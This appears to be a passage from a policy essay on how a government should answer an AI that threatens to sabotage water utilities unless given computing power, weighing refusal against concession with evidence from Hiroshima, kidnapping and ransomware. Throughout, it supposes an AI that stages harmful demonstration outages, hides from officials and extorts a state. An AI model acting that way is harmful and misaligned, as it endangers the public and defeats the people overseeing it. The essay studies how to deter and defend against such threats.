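Nobody can know how Japan would have responded to an explosion on an island, but its leaders' first response to the destruction of Hiroshima suggests that the panel was right. American Heritage's *What Were the Japanese Thinking?* (2026) says that army leaders insisted on an investigation before admitting that the United States had an atomic bomb. Admiral Toyoda, the chief of the naval staff, argued that the United States could have only enough material for a few bombs. A Carnegie Endowment account (2016) adds that the leadership reportedly told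 the cabinet the bomb could have been conventional. *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion* says that most cabinet members knew on 7 August that the bomb was probably atomic and that more might follow, yet the cabinet saw no need to change its policy.

Toyoda's argument was reasonable. Japan's own atomic research had taught its leaders how slow and expensive it was to make the material, and the United States had only two or three bombs available that August. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, had expected to need two, one to prove that the bomb existed and another to suggest that there were many more, which was largely a bluff.

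Officials facing an AI could reason as Toyoda did. One outage proves that the AI had access to one utility, and engineers who know how hard that access was to get can estimate how much more it probably has. Such an estimate can be roughly correct and still be a poor reason to refuse. The few remaining bombs were enough to destroy Nagasaki, where at least 40,000 people died.

The case is weaker evidence about what makes a target give in. Emperor Hirohito told his foreign minister on 8 August that the new weapon made it less and less possible to continue the war. But the Soviet Union attacked Japanese forces that night, the second bomb fell the next morning, and Japan's leaders feared that hunger and bombing were turning their people against them. Historians disagree about how much each factor mattered. Japan was also losing a war against an enemy that could keep bombing it with conventional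 weapons, whereas a government threatened by an AI may have suffered no harm before the first outage.

### Extortionists who release samples

Criminals who steal a company's files often publish a few of them, or send them to the company, before the deadline for payment. This is close to a pure demonstration of capability. It takes almost no effort and leaves most of the files unpublished, so the criminals keep most of their leverage. It also shows the victim what publication would look like, whereas someone threatening a water supply could show what an attack would look like only by hurting people.

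A sample of stolen files can still mislead, because the files might come from an older theft or be the only ones the criminals have. A careful victim therefore asks for particular files that only someone with full access could produce. Officials could likewise ask the AI to display a message on a control screen they choose, which would prove more than an outage in a town the AI had picked.

A sample doesn't show that the criminals will delete the remaining files if the company pays. Likewise, an outage gives officials no reason to think the AI will leave the water alone after a concession. If anything, an AI that harms a town to make a point seems less likely to keep its word.

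### How a demonstration can backfire

A demonstration attack can help defenders, because once engineers have found the software behind one outage, they know what to look for in the other utilities. Suppose this lets them reduce the possible harm from 100 to 40 before the deadline. With a 22% chance of attack, the expected loss from refusing falls from 22 to about 9, which is less than the cost of paying. The demonstration would then have made the AI's threat less effective, even though it also made the threat more believable.

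Other threateners also learn from a demonstration attack. Franck and colleagues expected a nuclear arms race to begin in earnest no later than the morning after the first demonstration. If a race was unavoidable, they wanted other countries to enter it as late as possible, and without knowing for certain that the "thing does work". If an AI showed how to stop a city's pumps, criminals and other AIs might soon use the same method, and utilities might improve their defences in response to them all.

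A demonstration also removes doubt about what the AI intends. Before the outage, some officials might have favoured talks or thought the message was a prank. Afterwards, they would find it much easier to justify closing data centres or asking other countries for help. They would also have a reason to act quickly, based on Goldstein's account of power shifts. If the AI can stop one town's pumps now and is improving fast, it will probably be able to do worse next year, so a government that expects to fight it eventually would rather fight now.

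On the other hand, Goldstein thinks conflict becomes more likely when the two sides disagree about who would win. He argues that AI abilities are unusually hard to measure, which makes bluffing more effective, and that people may be overconfident because they struggle to imagine an AI as anything but a servant. A demonstration could correct this overconfidence, and the government might then agree to a settlement it would otherwise have dismissed. But the AI would choose what to show, so officials could end up overestimating it.

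Attacking one utility might also unite the others. *Factors of extortion scenarios* compares a threat to destroy $10,000 of one person's money with a threat to destroy $1,000 belonging to each of ten people. If the ten retaliate together, the threatener has less to gain from each of them and just as much to lose. If they don't, it can extort them one at a time. Threatening all ten at once also gives each of them reasons not to pay, since the others might pay instead, and the attack might follow anyway if someone else refuses. An outage in one town would give the other utilities a strong reason to share what they know, but a frightened utility might try to make a private deal.

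### Whether paying after a demonstration rewards it

If a government pays only AIs that have proved they can attack, bluffers get nothing, but every capable AI has a reason to stage a demonstration attack. Suppose the payment is 10, and a demonstration costs the AI 0.2 and does harm of 3. The AI still gains 9.8, and the government loses 13 instead of 10. The government loses less than it would by paying every threatener only if fewer than about 77% of them can give a demonstration. That may be true at first, but the policy gives the others a reason to learn how.

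The government could avoid the extra harm by accepting only harmless proof, such as the message on a control screen, and announcing that any harmful demonstration will end the talks. An AI that could prove its access harmlessly would then have no reason to hurt anyone first. An AI with real access would still gain from extortion, so this rule improves a policy of conceding but does not amount to refusal.

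Defenders of refusal would go further and say that a government could decide beforehand that no demonstration will change its answer. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests a similar rule for an agent following an updateless decision theory, which chooses its policy as though it had not yet seen the evidence. Such an agent might ignore anything that makes a threat more credible. An AI that believed the government would keep to its decision would gain nothing by demonstrating, and might lose its hiding place. If it demonstrated anyway, officials could not treat that as a reason to give in, but they could still use what they had learned to search the other networks, move people who depend on a steady water supply, such as dialysis patients, and get the manual pumps ready.

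## What refusal has done in kidnapping and ransomware

Governments, families and companies have often had to answer kidnappers and ransomware gangs, though no government has yet had to answer an irrevocable threat from an AI. Their experience can help show whether refusing leads to fewer threats later, and what happens to the hostages or data already held. A policy that reduces later threats could still lead to bad outcomes for those hostages or data.

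### How the American policy began

In March 1973 the terrorist group Black September took two American diplomats hostage in Khartoum. Its demands included the release of Sirhan Sirhan, who had killed Senator Robert Kennedy. Asked about this at a press conference, President Nixon said the government would not give in to blackmail. Within hours of hearing the news, the hostage-takers killed both Americans and a Belgian official. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, says that Nixon's answer to one question became general policy. Jenkins was studying hostage-taking for the RAND Corporation at the time of that change, and his team found little evidence that refusing deterred kidnappers.

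The policy binds only the American government and doesn't stop families, employers or other governments from paying for Americans. In 1985 hijackers took an American airliner to Lebanon and demanded that Israel free more than 700 prisoners. Israel freed some of them during the crisis and 700 more after it, and said the releases during the crisis had nothing to do with the hijacking. The United States' only concession was a promise not to retaliate against Lebanon. Anyone who followed such cases could see that American hostages were valuable, so the American record can't show what a strict refusal would achieve.

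### Whether concessions lead to more kidnappings

*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) makes the best statistical case for refusing. It compares political kidnappings from 1978 to 2013 across three groups of victims: Americans and Britons, citizens of the rest of the European Union, and citizens of ten countries with a reputation for paying, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The paper models kidnappings as random events with an underlying rate, and estimates when that rate shifted and how it responds when kidnappers win concessions.

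Brandt and colleagues estimate that kidnappers' successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group, and 26% to 57% more over the whole period. Sandler told the university's press office that each concession leads to roughly one more abduction (Horner 2016, *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*). Brandt and Sandler (2009), in *Hostage taking*, had already found that past concessions did more to generate later kidnappings than any other factor they examined.

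The difference in policy between these groups is smaller than the labels suggest. Jenkins gives the share of cases in which someone made a concession:

| Nationality of hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Rest of the European Union | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries known for paying | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, kidnappers won concessions more often for American hostages than for citizens of the countries known for paying. Afterwards, they still won concessions in about a tenth of the American cases, and in only about a quarter of the cases involving citizens of those countries.

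Simple counts show no benefit from refusing. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) covers 1,185 Westerners taken by terrorists, militants and pirates since 2001, including 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. The American total is hard to compare with the others because the United States has far more people, and more of them may work in dangerous places. Britain and France are a fairer comparison because they have similar populations but opposite reputations for paying ransoms, and almost the same number of their citizens were kidnapped. Jenkins finds no drop in kidnappings of Americans after 1973 either. His database has 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s and 118 in the 1990s.

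These findings conflict partly because the researchers asked different questions. Brandt and colleagues estimate how many more Americans and Britons kidnappers would have taken if their governments had conceded more, and a count of actual victims can't rule out such an increase. Sandler himself expects Americans to be the main target whatever their government does, because terrorists also want publicity.

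The data are also thin. Kidnappers took about eight Americans a year on average, and never more than 19, so a few incidents can change the trend. Researchers disagree about whom to count: Horner reports 84 American victims since 2001, far fewer than New America, whose total includes hostages of pirates. Governments that pay usually deny it. When a Syrian affiliate of al-Qaeda released the American journalist Peter Theo Curtis in 2014 after talks with Qatar, many people assumed that someone had paid a ransom, though everyone involved denied it. A researcher who records such a case wrongly will misjudge what the kidnappers learned from it.

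Location may explain some of the rise that Brandt and colleagues attribute to concessions. Jenkins points out that al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans. Kidnappers often take whoever is available, and some criminal gangs sell their captives to terrorist groups. He cites a 2015 study by Loertscher and Milton that found nationality seemed to affect what happened to hostages but not who became one.

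If that is right, French ransoms encourage the kidnapping of Americans as well as French citizens. Comparing countries would then show no benefit from refusing, even if refusal by every country would sharply reduce kidnapping. I think this is the most plausible way to reconcile the studies. It also fits Jenkins's view that the evidence that paying encourages kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing deters it.

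Jenkins gives Brazil as an example of concessions encouraging more kidnappings. In September 1969 the government freed 15 prisoners to get the American ambassador back. Kidnappers then took the Japanese consul general, the German ambassador and the Swiss ambassador, and by December 1970 they were demanding 70 prisoners. But kidnappings also continued in Uruguay, where the government refused kidnappers' demands. By the mid-1970s kidnappings had declined in Brazil, Uruguay and Argentina. Jenkins thinks this was mainly because the governments had crushed the groups responsible, often brutally.

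### How much deterrence would be enough

Refusing is better when *q*/*r* is below *D*/*H*. If paying attracts 87% more kidnappings, a country that refuses still suffers about 53% (1/1.87) as many kidnappings as one that pays. Refusal is then the better policy only if meeting the demand does more than 53% as much damage as the threatened harm. In the water utilities case, meeting the demand does 10% as much damage, so refusal is better only if yielding attracts more than ten times as many threats. Even the highest estimate for kidnapping is less than twice as many.

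This comparison is rough and probably understates the benefit of refusing. The paying countries conceded in only about a quarter of cases, and a country that always paid might attract many more kidnappers. Ransoms also cause harm beyond the money lost. The Monkey Cage's *The U.S. believes that kidnapped journalist Austin Tice is still alive* (2018) puts the ransoms al-Qaeda affiliates received between 2008 and 2014 at $125 million, some of which presumably paid for attacks. But the kidnapping studies found far too little deterrence to prove that a government should refuse a catastrophic threat.

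### What happens to the hostages

The evidence on people already in captivity is less mixed. New America found that jihadist groups freed 81% of hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, but only 33% of Britons and 25% of Americans. All four Americans whom Islamic State held in Syria died, but it released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held there.

Refusal is only part of the reason jihadist groups killed American and British hostages so often. The groups were also at war with both countries, and killing their citizens served as revenge and propaganda. Jenkins notes that jihadists murdered 32% of their British hostages, while other kidnappers, many of whom wanted money and got it from private parties, murdered 6%. However, jihadists were also hostile to France, and they released French hostages far more often.

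France also changed its approach in 2010. After a failed raid to rescue the aid worker Michel Germaneau, President Sarkozy resolved to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. Twelve of the 16 French deaths in New America's database came after that raid. Some hostages died during rescue attempts or in reprisal for them, so the count doesn't isolate the effect of refusing to pay.

Combining the two sets of estimates gives a rough idea of whether refusal saves more hostages than it loses. Suppose a country that pays has 100 citizens taken hostage and 19 are never freed, as with European hostages of jihadists. If refusing reduced the number taken to 53 but only a quarter of those came home, 40 would never be freed. At the British rate, the number would be about 36. Refusal would leave roughly twice as many people dead or in captivity, even on the highest estimate of how well it deters kidnapping.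 Some of that difference comes from captors' hostility rather than policy, and the calculation leaves out anyone killed in attacks funded by ransoms. Even so, a government can't assume that deterrence saves more lives than refusing loses.

### Italy's attempt to make payment impossible

An Italian law of March 1991 required the authorities to freeze the assets of a kidnap victim's close family, which magistrates had previously done only when they chose to. It was meant to make refusal credible by keeping families from the money for a ransom.

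Kidnapping for ransom almost disappeared from Italy, but most of the fall came before the 1991 law meant to block ransom payments. In *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, a study of the Calabrian mafia, Barbieri and Mete (2021) count 511 cases in Italy between 1974 and 1984, or 46 a year, and about ten a year from 1985 to 1994. They call the law a weak explanation for the fall and give more weight to changes in policing and to politicians' fear of losing votes over the crime. They also think it highly likely that ransoms were still paid after 1991, some of them from secret state funds.

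Vannini, Detotto and Mccannon are more favourable in *Ransom Kidnapping*, saying that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent, though it may also affect how long victims are held and how many die. Given the timing of the Italian decline, I doubt that the law did much to start it, although it may have helped to complete it. According to The Monkey Cage, such laws also discourage families from reporting kidnappings, so official figures may exaggerate the fall.

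Kidnappers adapted to the freeze. In *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration*, Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2012) examined 134 kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010 in which the victim survived. After 1991, kidnappings either ended within days, before the authorities could act, or lasted about 200 days on average, perhaps because families had to raise the money secretly through friends. Only about 17 of the 134 cases came after the law. The researchers also tested statistically whether the law made very short kidnappings more common, but the estimated effect is practically zero, so the durations themselves are better evidence than the test.

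An AI could adapt to a payment ban in the same way, by demanding something a frightened manager could hand over within an hour. A ten-day deadline gives a government time to enforce its law, and an AI that knew about the law might set a shorter one.

One Italian case also shows that paying a ransom may not end the demands. Kidnappers took Cesare Casella in January 1988 and asked for eight billion lire. His family paid one billion that August, but the kidnappers called it a first instalment. Their later demands ranged from one to five billion. A magistrate froze the family's accounts, and armed police later ambushed the kidnappers at a planned handover. Casella freed himself after 743 days.

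### Ransomware and payment bans

Ransomware resembles the water utilities threat more closely. Criminals break into a network, lock or steal the data, and demand money. If they have locked it, the harm has already begun when the victim reads the demand, and it continues on its own after a refusal. Carrying out the threat therefore takes almost no effort or money, while a kidnapper needs much more of both to guard and feed a hostage for months.

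Cheap attacks also make refusal a weaker deterrent. Suppose an attack costs a gang £2,000 and the demand is £200,000. Attacks are then profitable if more than 1% of victims pay. If the share who pay fell from 40% to 20%, the gang would take half as much, but each attack would still bring in 20 times its cost on average. If software also made attacks cheaper, their number could rise while payments fell. So neither a fall in payments nor a rise in attacks is enough to show whether refusal is discouraging attackers.

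The British government intends to rely on refusal anyway. On 3 December 2026 it announced that it would ban ransomware payments by public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and councils, and by operators of critical infrastructure. The ban is not yet law, but the government plans to include it in a National Security Bill. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) calls the ban the first of its kind, but North Carolina in 2021 and Florida in 2022 passed laws that forbid state and local bodies to pay.

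Attackers may not know whom the ban covers. The government will tell operators privately if it counts them as critical infrastructure, but for security reasons it won't publish a full list. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim may pay, and got no answer. He adds that experts have doubted whether a partial ban would change whom criminals attack, since criminals mostly attack whoever is vulnerable.

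This is the problem of visibility (*s*) again. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is banned from paying, and a 40% chance that it would pay if allowed. The overall chance of payment is then 20%, above the one in six needed to make the threat against water utilities worthwhile. Secrecy would matter less for a large water company, which anyone could guess was on the list, than for its smaller suppliers.

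A partial ban may also move attacks elsewhere. Argentina's government took a hard line in the 1970s, and the guerrillas began kidnapping company executives instead. Ransom demands there rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. British companies outside the ban could attract more attacks in the same way, and a ransom from one of them would help a gang attack a hospital.

Britain is poorly placed to measure any of this. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, told Parliament that the government still lacked a comprehensive picture of ransomware incidents. Under the new plan, medium and large organisations will have to report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it and again after 28 days. These reports should eventually show whether attacks move from victims who are banned from paying to those who aren't, but there will be no good record from before the ban to compare them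 with. The government's announcement doesn't mention an earlier proposal to make victims not covered by the ban tell officials before paying.

The ban might not cover the threat to the water utilities. The Cabinet Office describes ransomware as software that encrypts or steals data, usually to extract a ransom. The AI is threatening to destroy control systems, and it wants computing power instead of money. If Parliament wants the law to deter threats like this, the bill will have to define both the attack and the payment more broadly.

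### What carries over to AI threats

Kidnappers can change their minds after a refusal. Uruguay's guerrillas took an American agricultural adviser in 1970 and demanded the release of 150 prisoners. The government refused, and the guerrillas let him go seven months later when he had a heart attack. Casella's captors cut their first demand by seven eighths. A ransomware gang can also accept less, or hand over the key to locked data weeks after the deadline. An AI that has planted software it can't stop has no such options. If its threat is refused, the harm follows unless engineers can prevent it, so the survival rates of hostages whose governments refused don't predict the outcome. Those rates are more useful for threats in which the AI has secretly kept a way to back down.

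Kidnapping and AI threats also differ in how many threateners there are to deter. Brandt and colleagues estimate how kidnappers in general respond to concessions, so their estimates don't apply if a single AI makes a single threat. The estimates would become relevant if many AI systems were looking for targets, or if one system threatened utilities every month.

Hostage cases also involve far less harm than an AI might threaten. The United States has mostly kept to its policy when a few lives were at stake, and even then the Reagan administration broke it. Kidnappings don't show whether a government would keep refusing if a whole country's water supply were at risk. Ransomware attacks on hospitals are a closer comparison, but hospitals can often restore their systems eventually, and the British ban has not yet been tested in a case where patients were dying.

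The human evidence may understate how well refusal would deter an AI. Many kidnappers don't know or care about their victims' governments. Of the 356 kidnappings of Americans in Jenkins's database, unknown perpetrators carried out 118, and he thinks most of those were criminals who would take a ransom from anyone. Ransomware gangs often pick victims with as little thought. An AI that spent months inside a country's water utilities could easily read the country's laws and its history of paying. If it wanted only computing power, it would also have less use for publicity than a terrorist group. Refusal fails to prevent many kidnappings because the kidnappers either don't know about the policy or want the propaganda, so *q* could be much lower for a well-informed AI that wanted only what it asked for. But this depends on the AI letting the policy affect its decision, and we can't infer from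 kidnappers' behaviour whether it would.

I expect the evidence on catching kidnappers to carry over best to AI systems. American families routinely pay ransoms in kidnappings within the United States, often with help from the FBI, yet such kidnappings are uncommon because the police usually catch the kidnappers. Jenkins considers arrests and the destruction of gangs the most powerful influence on how often kidnappings happen. This suggests that being able to trace AI systems and shut them down might prevent more threats than a law against paying them. That ability would have to exist before the AI planted its software, and it would deter only an AI that cared about surviving. Brandt and colleagues found that killing terrorists generally did not reduce kidnappings in a period when religious fundamentalists dominated terrorism.
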